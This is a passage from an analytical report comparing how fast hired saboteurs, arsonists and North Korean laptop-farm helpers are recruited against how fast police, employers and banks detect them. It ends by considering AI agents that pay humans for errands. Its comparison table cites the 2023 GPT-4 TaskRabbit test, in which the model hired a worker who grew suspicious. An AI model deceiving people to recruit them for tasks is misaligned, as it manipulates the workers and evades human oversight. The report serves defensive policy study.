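The practice exercise that OCCRP recorded suggests hiring can take longer than it did in Leyton. The Week also describes Wagner testing recruits between the first approach and the real task. Earl seems to have gone almost straight to the real task, perhaps because he already had criminal contacts, or because Wagner had little to lose if he failed.

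Failure seems to be common. Wagner's recruiter or Earl raised at least five possible attacks: the Leyton warehouse, another warehouse in the Czech Republic, the wine shop, the restaurant and the kidnapping. Only the first is known to have happened. On March 24 someone told Earl he could get to the Czech warehouse, but the judge does not mention a fire there. One organizer is too few to estimate a general failure rate. The recruiter could be careless in choosing people because he paid after the work, if at all, and could give the next job to someone else if an attack failed.

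Recruiters sometimes give their helpers a harmless explanation. NGL.media's *Puppets from the Telegram* describes a man in Poland who received $200 to buy video cameras and bring them to Warsaw. When another buying trip followed, the person giving the orders said the cameras were for the security of a new shop. The buyer handed them to a stranger, and the two men soon traveled to Rzeszów and installed one near the airport, a hub for Western military aid to Ukraine. Police later found it. A shop assistant selling the cameras had nothing to report. The buyer had more reason to doubt the explanation once he was helping install a camera near an airport instead of in a shop. For anyone else, the first visible sign of a problem was probably the installed camera.

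Other operations take much longer. VSquare, an investigative news site, traced explosive parcels that traveled between the Baltic states and Poland for almost a month in 2024, moved by people who included recruits from Telegram. That month could have given defenders ample time to respond, but only if someone had looked inside a parcel or asked why it was moving back and forth.

Identifying suspects quickly may not be enough either. On the evening of November 15, 2025, an explosion damaged the railway between Warsaw and Lublin, a supply route to Ukraine. A train driver reported the broken track the next morning. On November 18, Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament that investigators had identified two Ukrainian citizens who worked with Russian intelligence, and that both had already left for Belarus. The Polish authorities named their suspects within three days, compared with the 21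 days it took to arrest Earl, but they could no longer arrest them. Police could still arrest the London crew because its members had gone home after the attack.

A crew can also strike again before police identify it. In spring 2025, three fires broke out in five days at places linked to Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer. Police would have had to act within about four days of the first fire to prevent the third. At the opening of the trial, prosecutors said that a Russian-speaking Telegram contact called "El Money" had promised three men cryptocurrency for the attacks, Henrys reported for the radio station LBC. KCSI notes that the court never established who "El Money" was, although the BBC later linked the alias to a low-level Russian diplomat.

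### Europol's task force against hired violence

Criminal gangs hire strangers in much the same way for assaults, bombings and murders. Europol, the European Union's police agency, calls this "violence as a service". In April 2025 it set up a task force named GRIMM, which now includes police from 11 countries. Europol's *Operational Taskforce GRIMM* reports 193 arrests in the first six months and says most of the recruiting happens on social media.

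Slashdot's *193 Cybercrims Arrested, Accused of Plotting 'Violence-As-a-Service'*, quoting The Register, gives the roles:

| Role | Arrests in the first six months |
|---|---|
| Recruiters | 84 |
| People who carried out or planned the violence | 63 |
| Enablers, who helped provide the service | 40 |
| Instigators, who ordered it | 6 |

Europol's published totals do not show how many attacks police prevented, because they do not separate people who had carried out violence from people who were planning it. Fudzilla's *Europol taskforce crushes online violence-for-hire gangs across Europe* (2025) reports that police stopped all 63 people before they could act, but this is almost certainly a misreading. The Register's wording covers both groups, and Fudzilla's own examples include arrests for a shooting or attack that had already taken place.

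A later report makes it even less likely that police usually arrive in time. osna.fm's *Europol Exposes International Crackdown on Organized Contract Crime Network*, citing the German newspaper *Welt*, divides the 280 people arrested in the first year into 180 masterminds and about 100 minors who had carried out the acts. These figures are rough at best, because they leave no room for adult attackers or anyone caught before an attack, and "masterminds" must include many of the recruiters and enablers. But if even half of the minors had already acted, dozens of attacks had gone ahead.

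Police have arrested suspects both before and after attacks. On October 1, 2025, police in the Netherlands arrested two suspects in an attempted murder that had taken place 142 days earlier, on May 12, in the German town of Tamm. In Spain, police arrested six people on July 1, 2025, for plotting a murder, and seized their guns and ammunition.

The Crown Prosecution Service's *Teen ‘hitman’ guilty of UK murder plot* describes another planned killing. Johannes Natland, a Norwegian teenager, agreed to kill someone in Britain for a Swedish crime group with links to the Iranian state. He flew to Manchester on March 17 on an emergency passport, two days before the planned killing, and collected weapons that others had hidden for him in woodland. Police arrested him in his hotel room with two guns. If his arrival was the first sign of the plot, police had at most two days to stop him, but they may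 have had earlier intelligence and therefore more time.

None of these cases gives the date the hired person accepted the job, so the hiring time can't be calculated. Europol describes the trend only in general terms. In its 2025 threat assessment, quoted in ASIS International's *Violence as a Service Recruits Young People*, it writes that gangs sometimes recruit helpers in online group chats for single tasks such as surveillance and transport, and that this shortens the time needed to set up an attack. The four days from order to fire in Leyton remain the best measurement.

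The same assessment warns that hurried recruits often know little about the victim or the place and may hurt the wrong people. ABC News (2026) reports that a teenager recruited to kill someone killed another teenager, a Swedish boy named Rio. Detectives told Rio's mother that he had been in the wrong place at the wrong time. The risk of such mistakes gives a gang that wants a particular person dead more reason to take time preparing than an employer who only wants to spread fear.

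*Europol GRIMM taskforce nets 280 arrests as 'violence for hire' spreads* (Blackburn, 2026) reports that Swedish gangs increasingly recruit children under 15, whom prosecutors cannot legally charge. Arresting the attacker does little to stop such a gang, because it can recruit another child. Europol has therefore concentrated on recruiters and organizers.

Arrests fell from 193 in the first six months to 87 in the next six, but the totals alone don't show why. Hired violence may have declined, the easiest suspects may already have been in custody, or investigators may have moved on to organizers abroad, who take longer to catch.

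The Brussels Times' *EU Most Wanted list expands as Europol tackles ‘violence-as-a-service’* (2026) adds that in its first year the task force identified 1,417 people and more than 14,000 accounts connected with hired violence. That is about ten accounts per person, although some may belong to people not yet identified. Closing one account is unlikely to delay a recruiter who has several others.

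Platforms could still make recruiting harder by closing accounts in groups or blocking the posts. Blackburn reports that police have met Google, Meta, TikTok and Snapchat to discuss this. A Swedish police superintendent welcomed the talks but said that some platforms "still won't come to the table", without naming them. Telegram is not among the four companies, but that does not prove it refused to take part.

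The most recent arrests were of suspected organizers. Albanian Daily News' *Ordering Violence from Abroad* (2026) reports that police in Spain, Morocco and France caught five of them in August and September 2026. One, a 21-year-old Swede, had been on the EU's public list of most wanted fugitives since May, and police found him in Sitges, Spain, on August 1. They suspect him of involvement in around 20 serious violent offenses and of training young recruits to kill. If they are right, his arrest came too late to prevent about 20 crimes and could only prevent any he would have ordered next.

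## Americans paid to host laptops for North Korean workers

The hired attackers in Europe needed only days or hours for each job. North Korea's government has earned money for years from a scheme that depends on slower help from Americans who keep computers running in their homes.

The scheme places North Korean programmers in remote jobs at Western companies. They live in North Korea, China, Russia or other countries, apply under stolen, borrowed or invented identities, and pass much of their pay to their government. US employers usually send new remote employees a laptop, so the programmers pay a US resident to receive it and keep it online while they control it from abroad. Investigators call a home with many such laptops a "laptop farm".

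Many of the programmers do the work they applied for, so the employer may notice no harm. But Gerut (2025) reports in *An American who helped North Korean IT workers rake in $17.1 million* that the scheme brings in up to $600 million a year, according to a UN estimate, and that the money helps pay for nuclear weapons. Some programmers also steal data. People whose identities they use can owe tax on wages they never earned, and one person could not get unemployment benefits because someone else was working under their Social Security number.

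### Christina Chapman's three years

In March 2020 Christina Chapman, a former waitress who had just finished a coding course, got a LinkedIn message asking her to "be the U.S. face" of a company that found jobs for overseas IT workers. She took the job and ended up with a house full of laptops, according to The Wall Street Journal's *North Korea Infiltrates U.S. Remote Jobs* (2025). The later dates in the table come mostly from the US Justice Department, including two of its releases on the IRS website.

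| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Chapman, then living in Minnesota, receives the message |
| About October 2020 | She starts working for the programmers |
| May 2022 | The FBI and two government departments publicly warn about North Korean IT workers |
| By January 2023 | She has moved to a four-bedroom house in Arizona |
| October 27, 2023 | The FBI searches the house and finds more than 90 laptops |
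| May 15, 2024 | Authorities arrest her, and a court unseals the charges the next day |
| February 11, 2025 | She pleads guilty |
| July 24, 2025 | A judge sentences her to 102 months in prison |

Hiring Chapman took about seven months, from the programmers' message to the start of her work. This is an estimate, because the exact date the first laptop arrived is not public and the programmers must have decided to look for help before they wrote to her. They probably did not need her sooner. Investigators told the *Journal* that the North Koreans send thousands of such requests, so other people may have accepted while Chapman was still deciding.

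As with the New York cash machine crew, the slow part of the hiring happened only once. After she agreed, each new job needed little more than her address. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) counts 309 US companies and two international ones over three years, an average of one new company every three and a half days.

Detection and response together took about 36 months if the first signal was her first work, or 43 months if it was the LinkedIn message. The FBI must have recognized the problem before its October 27, 2023 search, which required a warrant, but it has not published when, so the total cannot be divided into detection lag and response lag. The FBI ended her part in the scheme by removing the laptops during the search. She was arrested 201 days later and sentenced 435 days after that.

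If the harm began with Chapman's work in October 2020, defenders had a response window of seven months after the message, and the margin was 7 − 43 = −36 months. The programmers earned $17.1 million in 36 months, or about $475,000 a month. A search in May 2022, when the government published its warning, would still have kept them from earning roughly $8 million of that, and probably more, since her involvement kept growing.

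Even the investigators took a long time to see the scheme's full scale. The IRS's *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme aimed at denying revenue* (2024), published almost seven months after the search, put the programmers' earnings at $6.8 million or more. By the time she pleaded guilty, that figure had more than doubled.

Chapman told the FBI that she had no idea North Korea was involved, and the *Journal* found no indication that she knew. But she did know that she was breaking the law, because in August 2023 she warned several of the programmers that she could go to federal prison for falsifying documents. She was therefore unwitting in the same limited sense as the men who burned the Leyton warehouse. Her fees came to $176,850, about 1% of the programmers' wages, and at one point she had so much work that she hired two assistants.

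### What others could have noticed

Each employer saw only its own part of the scheme. Wages averaged about $55,000 per company, roughly six months' pay for a programmer earning a little over $100,000 a year. Some companies soon fired a programmer for bad work, but that ended one job without exposing the others. According to the Justice Department's *Arizona Woman Pleads Guilty in Fraud Scheme That Illegally Generated $17 Million*, many of the jobs came through staffing firms. In those cases, neither the firm, which handled the application, nor its client, which saw the work, had all the information.

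An employer with several of these workers had a better chance of detecting them. The *Journal* describes a cybersecurity company that discovered around 2023 that it had nine, all from staffing agencies. Two of them logged in through Chapman's home every morning. A company with only one such worker could not have found that shared location in its own records.

Requests for helpers went out through job and freelance platforms, where they looked much like other messages offering remote work. The platforms had a clearer warning from the website of Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who advertised accounts on US platforms under false identities. Prosecutors said he managed as many as 871 identities and had handled $920,000 in payments since July 2018. The Justice Department seized the website in May 2024. Like Wagner's advertisements on Telegram, the website showed what was for sale but not which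 companies would be harmed.

Delivery firms brought Chapman at least 139 devices, counting those the FBI found and the 49 she sent abroad. That is an average of one every eight days, which is not unusual for someone who works with computers. Her outgoing parcels were stranger, because 35 went to Dandong, a Chinese city on the North Korean border. But she sent only about one a month there, and she moved to another state during the scheme, so no local driver would have seen all the parcels.

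Payroll providers could see a name and an account for each employee, but Chapman's bank could see wages from different companies, earned under different names, arriving in her accounts before she sent the money on. US banks have to report suspicious payments, but the Justice Department's releases do not mention any report from her bank.

Several government offices also held part of the evidence. The Department of Homeland Security received false information on more than 100 occasions. The tax and Social Security authorities received wage reports under 68 stolen identities. The programmers used each identity at an average of four or five companies. A person can legitimately have that many employers in three years, so the reports alone would not have proved fraud. The victims could complain about a wrong tax bill, but only after the companies had paid the wages, and they could not have known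 about Chapman's house.

Chapman had more than 100,000 followers on TikTok, and a June 2023 video about her breakfast showed at least ten open laptops on racks behind her. She told her followers that she was in the "computer business".

Any two of the companies could have found a strong clue by comparing the addresses where they sent laptops, but they had no reason to do so, and employers do not usually share their employees' addresses. Three years of warning signs were of little use because no single observer, except perhaps the bank, saw enough of the pattern.

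The programmers had less success with the government. They tried three times to get into two federal agencies and generally failed. The radio station WYSU (2025) identified them as Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Federal Protective Service. Stricter checks before hiring may explain the difference, though three attempts are too few to be sure.

### Employers that noticed within minutes or days

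KnowBe4, a company that trains employees to recognize online fraud, stopped a fake worker on the evening he started using its laptop. The worker had passed four video interviews and a background check, according to *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (Sjouwerman, 2024). Monitoring software detected suspicious activity on his account at 9:55 p.m. on July 15, 2024. When the security team contacted him, he blamed a router problem but would not take a call. The team disconnected the laptop from the network at about 10:20 p.m.

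The 25-minute response depended on night staff who could isolate a computer before they knew for certain who was using it. KnowBe4 also limits what new employees can access, and it reports that it lost no data. But the company detected the man because he immediately tried to load malicious software. A programmer who only did the job would not have set off that alarm. KnowBe4's *North Korean Fake Employees Are Everywhere* acknowledges that the company was partly lucky as well as prepared. The 25 minutes also exclude the application and interviews, when the company had its first chance to notice him.

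Another employer, a client of the security company LevelBlue, took ten days to detect and respond to a suspected North Korean worker. LevelBlue says he started on Friday, August 15, 2025. The following Thursday, software flagged a login from an unusual place. On Friday a second login matched an entry in a database where more than 450,000 participants share signs of attacks, and on Monday the client closed the account. The detection lag was seven days from his first day, and the response lag was three days, mostly a weekend.

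Luu, an engineer at LevelBlue, says the response came one business day after the first suspicious activity. That is right only if the count starts with Friday's match, not Thursday's alert. LevelBlue sells this kind of monitoring and has an interest in making it look fast. Still, the case shows how an employer can benefit from what others have seen. The first alert showed only that the login was unusual, and it was the database that connected it with North Korean workers elsewhere.

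Nisos, a company that investigates such applicants for its clients and so has more practice than all but a few employers, avoided sending a laptop at all. Nisos' *Exposing a Fraudulent DPRK Candidate* (2026) reports that in June 2025 the company identified a suspected North Korean among its own job applicants by researching his background and asking him targeted questions.

Some companies seem to have learned that they had hired North Korean workers only when the police told them. In late 2024, a life-sciences company got a laptop back after the FBI raided a laptop farm on the East Coast. A security specialist found seven custom-written programs on it that gave the user hidden access to the company's network, including one that could spy on video meetings.

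### Whether detection has become faster

The best figure for typical cases comes from Mandiant, a Google company that investigates computer intrusions. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 122 days before detection for incidents involving North Korean IT workers in 2025, compared with 14 days for all intrusions. The true median for these workers is probably longer, since the figure excludes those who remain undetected. Someone on $100,000 a year would earn about $33,000 in 122 days.

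One year's median can't show whether employers are catching these workers sooner, but nothing else in Mandiant's data suggests that they are. The median time to detection for all intrusions rose from 11 days to 14, which Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) attributes largely to espionage and North Korean IT workers. The workers may have become harder to detect, or they may just make up more of the cases. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that nearly every Fortune 500 company had hired one. ITPro's *North Korean IT workers* describes a case in which up to ten got into the same company within six months.

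The FBI has started searching many homes at once. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from The Record, a computer security news site, and those for 2026 come from Greig (2026), *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*.

| Date | Places searched | Devices seized | Average per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Chapman's house | more than 90 | more than 90 |
| October 2024 | 8 in three states | more than 70 | about 9 |
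| June 2025 | 21 in 14 states | about 137 | 6 or 7 |
| September 2026 | more than 40 in Texas | 187 | fewer than 5 |

The averages may have fallen because the FBI now finds laptop farms before they grow, or because the North Koreans have spread their laptops over more homes, which would leave neighbors and delivery drivers less to notice at each one. Some of the homes were only suspected laptop farms and may not have hosted any laptops.

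The charges from October 2026 do not suggest faster detection. In *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*, Otto (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse two Americans and others of using false identities to hold jobs at more than 70 companies from 2019 through 2025. Greig reports that the two allegedly hosted laptops until 2026, about seven years after they began and four years after the government's first warning. The wages totaled about $3 million, or some $43,000 per company, so each employer also saw only a small part of the scheme. The Justice Department has not confirmed whether the charges are connected to the Texas searches.

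Finding one laptop farm may not lead investigators quickly to the next. One of Didenko's customers had asked for a laptop to go from a farm in his network to Chapman's house. The FBI searched her house in October 2023 but did not search the four homes linked to Didenko until May 2024, 194 days later. It may have waited to avoid warning him, since Polish police arrested him the day before those searches began.

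CrowdStrike, a security company that helped with the 2026 investigation, expects the loss of a laptop farm to have only a limited, mostly local effect. The programmers have also changed their methods. According to the FBI, some now pay freelancers in Pakistan, India or Nigeria to do the work. The FBI says no single warning sign will catch the programmers and recommends several kinds of checks throughout a person's employment, because crude filters would also reject honest applicants.

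The North Koreans now hire Americans for more than hosting laptops. Greig reports that paid helpers have gone in person to threaten companies that removed the programmers' accounts.

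## How quickly payments can be stopped

Christina Chapman's bank handled wages in many different names for three years, and nobody is known to have stopped the payments. Banks can freeze money within hours of being told which payment to look at, but by then it has often been moved, because transfers that used to take a day or more now take seconds.

### How fast money reaches a worker

The US has two systems for instant bank transfers, and both run day and night. FedNow, which the Federal Reserve operates, moves money in seconds and carried 2.73 million payments in the first quarter of 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *FedNow’s Rate Limit Increase to $10 Million* (2026). U.S. Bank reports that the older RTP network averages more than 1.5 million payments a day. Both systems now allow up to $10 million per payment. Since October 2025, EU law has required banks in the euro area to offer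 instant transfers that arrive within ten seconds.

Other payment methods can be just as fast but differ in who can still intervene. Stablecoins are digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar.

| Method | When the worker can use the money | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Instant bank transfer | Within seconds | The sender's bank beforehand, or the recipient's bank while the money is still there |
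| Card payment | Approval takes seconds, the payout usually a day or more | The card issuer at approval, or the payment company before the payout |
| Platform escrow | After the employer approves the work or a deadline passes | The platform, until it releases the money |
| Stablecoin | Within seconds or minutes | The issuer, if it can freeze its tokens, or the exchange where the worker cashes out |

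Escrow gives a defender the most time to stop a payment, but the worker does the job before being paid, so withholding the money can at most discourage the worker from taking another job.

A payment limit set in advance works before anyone has recognized a crime, like the daily card limit that could have cut short the cash machine thefts. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow® Service launches new risk mitigation features and $1 million transaction limit* describes a feature that lets banks cap the value and frequency of payments for different groups of customers. Such a cap could slow an employer who pays hundreds of workers, but not one who pays for a single errand.

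An identity check can also delay the first payment. Software that compares an identity document with a selfie can finish in minutes, while a manual review may take days. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *2026 Risk Officer Report* (2026) found that 71% of the 403 US banks and credit unions surveyed reviewed new account holders by hand to find possible money mules, and 36% used automated reviews. But employers can choose where to apply for an account. Payment Expert (2025) reports that criminals in Britain prefer smaller banks and payment firms, partly because these accept customers faster. Employers who borrow someone else's account skip the check.

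### From a victim's report to a freeze

The FBI's Recovery Asset Team, set up in 2018, tries to freeze money after it has left the victim's account. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* sets out the steps. The victim asks their own bank to recall the transfer and files a complaint with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center that includes the receiving account's details. If the case meets the team's criteria, the team sends those details to a contact at the receiving bank and asks for a freeze. The bank replies, and the team informs the local FBI office. If the team learns which account the money has since moved to, it can request a freeze there too.

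The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) gives the results for 2025. The table's figure for the amount sent abroad is the FBI's overall total minus its domestic total.

| | Within the US | Abroad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 3,574 | 326 | 3,900 |
| Attempted theft | $833 million | $331 million | $1,164 million |
| Frozen | $507 million | $172 million | $679 million |
| Share frozen | 61% | 52% | 58% |

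The lower rate abroad may reflect the longer chain of requests. According to FinCEN (2026), the US Treasury's financial crime unit, law enforcement first reviews the complaint and refers it to FinCEN, which then contacts its counterpart in the other country. That counterpart still has to get the money stopped.

The 58% is a share of the money, so a few large freezes could raise it even if most victims lost everything. Freezing money also doesn't guarantee its return. In the program for transfers abroad, FinCEN counts $268.2 million stopped since January 20, 2025, and $157.3 million recovered, though some of the rest may still be in the process of being returned. And the team handles only a small part of all fraud. The FBI received more than 80,000 complaints in 2025 about fake technical support and people posing as officials, with losses above $2.9 billion.

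Freezing an account can protect later victims. In March 2025 a homebuyer in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account after receiving an email that seemed to come from a title company. The team got the account frozen and learned that its owner was also a scam victim, who had been told to send $1 million to Hong Kong. In April a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the transfer, and the city's bank recalled it.

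Having a known contact at the bank also matters. In August 2025, other homebuyers lost $449,000 in a similar fraud.

Their lawyers could not reach the receiving bank. When the FBI team asked for a freeze, the bank confirmed that the full amount was still there and on hold.

This process starts when a victim complains. When an employer willingly pays a worker, both want the payment to go through, so the first person with a reason to call the bank may be someone the work has harmed, such as the owner of a warehouse that is already on fire. The process can start sooner if the employer pays with stolen money, because the victim of the theft can also complain. Even then, the FBI warns that someone who takes over an account may send 50 or more payments at once to accounts at several banks, each of which may need its own freeze.

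### Minutes, hours and days

The FBI's annual figures don't break down the success rate by how soon the transfer was reported. FinCEN says it is most likely to stop or recover a transfer if law enforcement hears about it within 72 hours. The 72-hour limit used to be a requirement of the FBI process, and ALTA's *Hit by Wire Transfer Fraud?* (2019) lists it along with a minimum of $50,000 and a destination abroad.

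British data suggest that 72 hours is often far too long. In *Following the Fraud*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defense and security think tank, Westmore and Owen (2025) examined £7.2 million that left known money mule accounts at Lloyds Bank in the summer of 2024. A money mule receives and passes on money for someone else, knowingly or not.

| Time after the money arrived | Share still in the account |
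|---|---|
| 15 minutes | about 72% |
| 1 hour | about 47% |
| 24 hours | less than 15% |

Several differences may explain why the FBI team freezes 58% when so little is left after a day in the British data. The team's cases average almost $300,000, and a transfer of that size is harder to spend or withdraw unnoticed. The team also selects its cases and can follow the money to a second account. The British figures come from one bank, which also funded the study, in a country where nearly all such fraud uses instant transfers.

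A New Zealand case shows how much a long delay can cost. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Nothing about transactions or use of mule account gave bank grounds* (2026) describes a man who sent $270,000 to a mule account in two payments, on January 16 and 19, 2023. He discovered the fraud on February 11, and his bank recovered $9,995, less than 4%. Another bank had sent a warning about the account on February 3, but that was already 15 days after his last payment.

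### How long mule accounts last

A bank that closes a mule account quickly can at least prevent its next use. It is hard to tell how quickly banks do this because sources describe the best-known figure in two different ways. *Three quarters of money mules evade early detection*, a press release on Finextra from the data company Synectics, reports a median of eight months before a mule first misuses an account. UK Finance, the banking trade body, gives eight months as the average time until someone intercepts a mule in an existing account. Both probably draw on the same research. The Synectics wording is more specific, and if it is right, the account is harmless for most of the eight months.

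Synectics, which sells screening to banks, found that a mule's first and third offenses are typically two weeks apart and often at different banks. A bank that reviews its customers once a year would usually miss all three offenses.

A stricter identity check at account opening would not catch most of these people either. About 60% of the mule accounts in the Lloyds data were more than a year old, and about 20% were more than five years old. Their owners had passed the check long before, perhaps without intending to commit a crime.

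In the US survey, about half of the institutions reported discovering mule accounts only after a loss, and 53% learned of them from another institution. Fewer than a third screened payments in real time. After finding a mule account, 58% at least sometimes suspended it for review, and 34% at least sometimes left it open and reported it to FinCEN.

### Reports that arrive after the payment

US banks must report suspicious transactions within 30 days of first detecting facts that may justify a report, according to eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, the official online text of the rule. If the bank has no suspect, it can take another 30 days to identify one, up to a total of 60. If the activity continues, the next report is due 120 days after the previous one, according to the lawyer ReVeal.

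A suspicious activity report goes to FinCEN, where investigators can use it to connect names, accounts and payments, but it doesn't freeze anything. The bank must keep it secret from the customer. These reports are useful against a scheme that lasts for years, such as Chapman's, but too slow for a single attack. Suppose a bank had noticed something on March 16, 2024, by which time Dylan Earl had his orders to attack the Leyton warehouse, and had taken the full 30 days to file. Its report would have arrived on April 15, 26 days after the fire and five days after his arrest.

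Banks can act faster. In urgent cases, such as ongoing money laundering, the rule requires them to phone law enforcement immediately. They can also warn one another, but in the US survey only 18% of institutions regularly shared information through FinCEN's voluntary scheme, and 23% had not enrolled.

The reporting deadlines will probably stay. FinCEN proposed new rules for banks in April 2026, but K2 Integrity, a consulting firm, notes that the proposal does not change the reporting requirements. JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* quotes FinCEN's admission that no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit payment.

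### Britain's four-day delay

Since October 30, 2024, British banks have had more time to stop a suspicious payment before it leaves. They normally have to complete a transfer by the end of the next business day. DLA Piper's *Payment execution time limits* (2024) describes the extension as 72 hours, and the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) puts the extended limit at the end of the fourth business day after the bank receives the order.

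If a customer orders a payment on Monday, the bank has until the end of Tuesday to establish reasonable grounds for suspecting fraud. The fact that a payment is unusual is not enough by itself. If the bank has grounds, it can hold the money until the end of Friday while it contacts the customer, the police or the receiving bank, but it has to release the money as soon as it has resolved its suspicion.

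Four business days is a long time compared with the 15 minutes in which more than a quarter of the money left the Lloyds accounts. But the rule covers only fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. It would apply if an employer deceived someone into paying a worker, but not if the employer paid the worker from their own account. In that case the bank would have to rely on money laundering law, under which it can ask the National Crime Agency for clearance before handling money it suspects is criminal.

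The rule also excludes payments not made entirely in sterling within the UK, and card payments that the recipient initiates. It wouldn't cover a stablecoin payment from a recruiter abroad either.

### A few hundred euros for an attack

RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing* draws on an expert workshop in Warsaw in November 2025 and on interviews with companies that trace cryptocurrency. It puts typical payments to hired saboteurs in Europe at a few hundred to a few thousand euros. Recruiters have offered a few dollars for graffiti, $400 for installing a camera and up to $10,000 for murder.

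Most of these sums are too small to stand out. US banks must report suspicious transactions only if they total at least $5,000, counting related payments together, although they may report smaller ones. Britain's Faster Payments system carried 5.09 billion transfers worth £4.2 trillion in 2024, according to Westmore and Owen, an average of about £825 each. A saboteur's few hundred euros would be a below-average payment and could pass for the price of a used bicycle or a share of the rent.

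Screening by amount could achieve little, as a rough calculation shows. The Center for Strategic and International Studies counted 34 Russian-linked cases of arson or serious sabotage in 2024, according to RUSI. Suppose each involved ten payments and all 340 went through Faster Payments. Software that flagged only one transfer in 10,000 would still raise about 1,400 alerts a day. Even if it caught all 340 payments, only about one alert in 1,500 would be correct. The real proportion would be lower, because most of the attacks took place outside Britain and saboteurs most often get paid in cryptocurrency.

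Small payments also leave accounts quickly. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank lacked sufficient evidence to report customer as complicit in scam* describes a New Zealand account that received $300 from a scam in February 2026. Before the bank could contact the account holder, someone had spent it on groceries and online services and withdrawn some in cash.

Investigators can learn more from the links between payments than from the amounts. In one case RUSI describes, three saboteurs working for Russian military intelligence each received about $1,000 in the stablecoin USDT from the same broker's wallet. An investigator who knew about that wallet after the first payment could have looked for the other two recipients. None of the money passed through services that hide its origin, so tracing it was fairly simple. But authorities usually learn which wallets a recruiter uses only after arresting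 someone, and a cash desk can change its wallet address with a few clicks.

Workers can take longer to turn cryptocurrency into cash than to receive it. A recruiter paid Laken Pavan, a Canadian teenager, about $600 in Bitcoin for scouting in Poland, and Pavan had to travel from Denmark to Poland to cash it. RUSI considers this conversion the weakest point in the chain and wants stricter identity checks at exchanges and cash desks, many of which ask for little or no documentation. It also recommends faster procedures for freezing wallets, to close what it calls the "speed gap" between payments and investigations.

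Freezing payments would not have prevented the attack on the Leyton warehouse, because the attackers acted before anyone had paid them. In Lithuania, the 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA store got a used car instead of the promised €10,000. Some experts at the workshop wanted to publicize such broken promises to potential recruits. That might deter more people than blocking payments, because they could hear about it before accepting a job.

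### Payment systems for AI agents

In 2025, companies began introducing payment systems designed for AI agents. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced that September, uses digitally signed instructions called mandates. Users approve the exact purchase and price if they are present, but they can also sign a mandate in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline, that lets the agent buy while they are away without asking again. The mandates record what the user authorized and what the agent bought.

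The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe introduced the same month, gives the seller a payment token that works only for that seller, up to a set amount and until a set time. At launch, the user had to confirm each purchase. Coinbase's x402, introduced in May 2025, lets software pay for online services in stablecoins without opening an account with the seller. x402 itself requires no human approval, and any spending limit has to come from the wallet.

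These safeguards mainly protect users from agents that overspend or buy the wrong thing. They don't protect anyone from a user who wants to cause harm, because that user will sign the mandate. Approving each purchase might add a few minutes to hiring time, and a mandate signed in advance adds no time. The records could help investigators connect many small payments to one employer if the employer's identity is genuine and the companies holding the records share them.

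Spending limits restrict how many workers an AI can hire more than how quickly it can hire them. At RentAHuman's median price of $25, the $250 on GPT-4's debit card in the 2023 test would have paid for ten errands, and Luna's $100,000 would have paid for 4,000. A limit low enough to prevent even one errand would also prevent most ordinary shopping.

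## The cases compared, and what changes when the employer is an AI

A payment limit caps how many people an employer can hire, but in several of the documented cases a few people were enough. The table compares hiring times with the time it took anyone to react. Where no source separates detection lag from response lag, the table gives their total.

| Case | Hiring time | First signal | Detection lag | Response lag | First act | Later acts |
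|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT's balloon hunt, 2009 | About 45 hours | Public website | No opponent | No opponent | Succeeded | None planned |
| Cash machine theft, February 2013 | Up to 12 weeks in advance, then minutes | First withdrawals | At least 10 hours 26 minutes in total | Included in total | $40 million stolen | Chief organizer arrested after 302 days |
| Chapman's laptop farm, 2020–2023 | About 7 months | LinkedIn message, or her first work | 43 or 36 months in total | Included in total | Wages paid | Her farm closed, others continued |
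| GPT-4's TaskRabbit test, 2023 | At least 16 minutes | First contact with the worker | 57 minutes until the worker grew suspicious | No response | Account opened | Login failed for technical reasons |
| Leyton fire, 2024 | At most 4 days | A message 3 days earlier, or the fire | 24 or 21 days in total | Included in total | Warehouse burned | Mayfair attacks prevented |
| Fake worker at KnowBe4, 2024 | Not public | Malicious software on his first evening | Close to zero | 25 minutes | Stopped | Stopped |
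| Fake worker at LevelBlue's client, 2025 | Not public | First day at work | 7 days | 3 days | Ten days of access | Account closed |
| Natland's planned killing in Britain | Not public | His arrival, or earlier intelligence | At most 2 days in total from his arrival | Included in total | Prevented | None known |
| Suspicious posts on RentAHuman, 2026 | Not measured | Job post | Not measured, some posts up for days | Not measured | Mostly unknown | Unknown |
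| Stockholm café, 2026 | At most 17 days | Job posting | No opponent | No opponent | Opened | Still trading in November |

Defenders prevented the first harmful act in only two of these cases, the intrusion at KnowBe4 and the planned killing. KnowBe4's night staff saw the alarm and could disconnect the laptop themselves, whereas in the Leyton and Chapman cases the evidence was scattered among several organizations.

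### What separates hours from weeks

Recruiting in advance makes the biggest difference. It let the New York cash machine crew start within minutes of a signal, without giving defenders more time to respond.

How long hiring takes depends less on the number of steps than on what each step involves. Recruitment for the Leyton fire passed through four people in at most four days, because each step was little more than a message to a friend or contact. The Stockholm café filled a position in one step, but this may have taken 17 days because an applicant had to see the advertisement, sit an interview and wait for the café to open.

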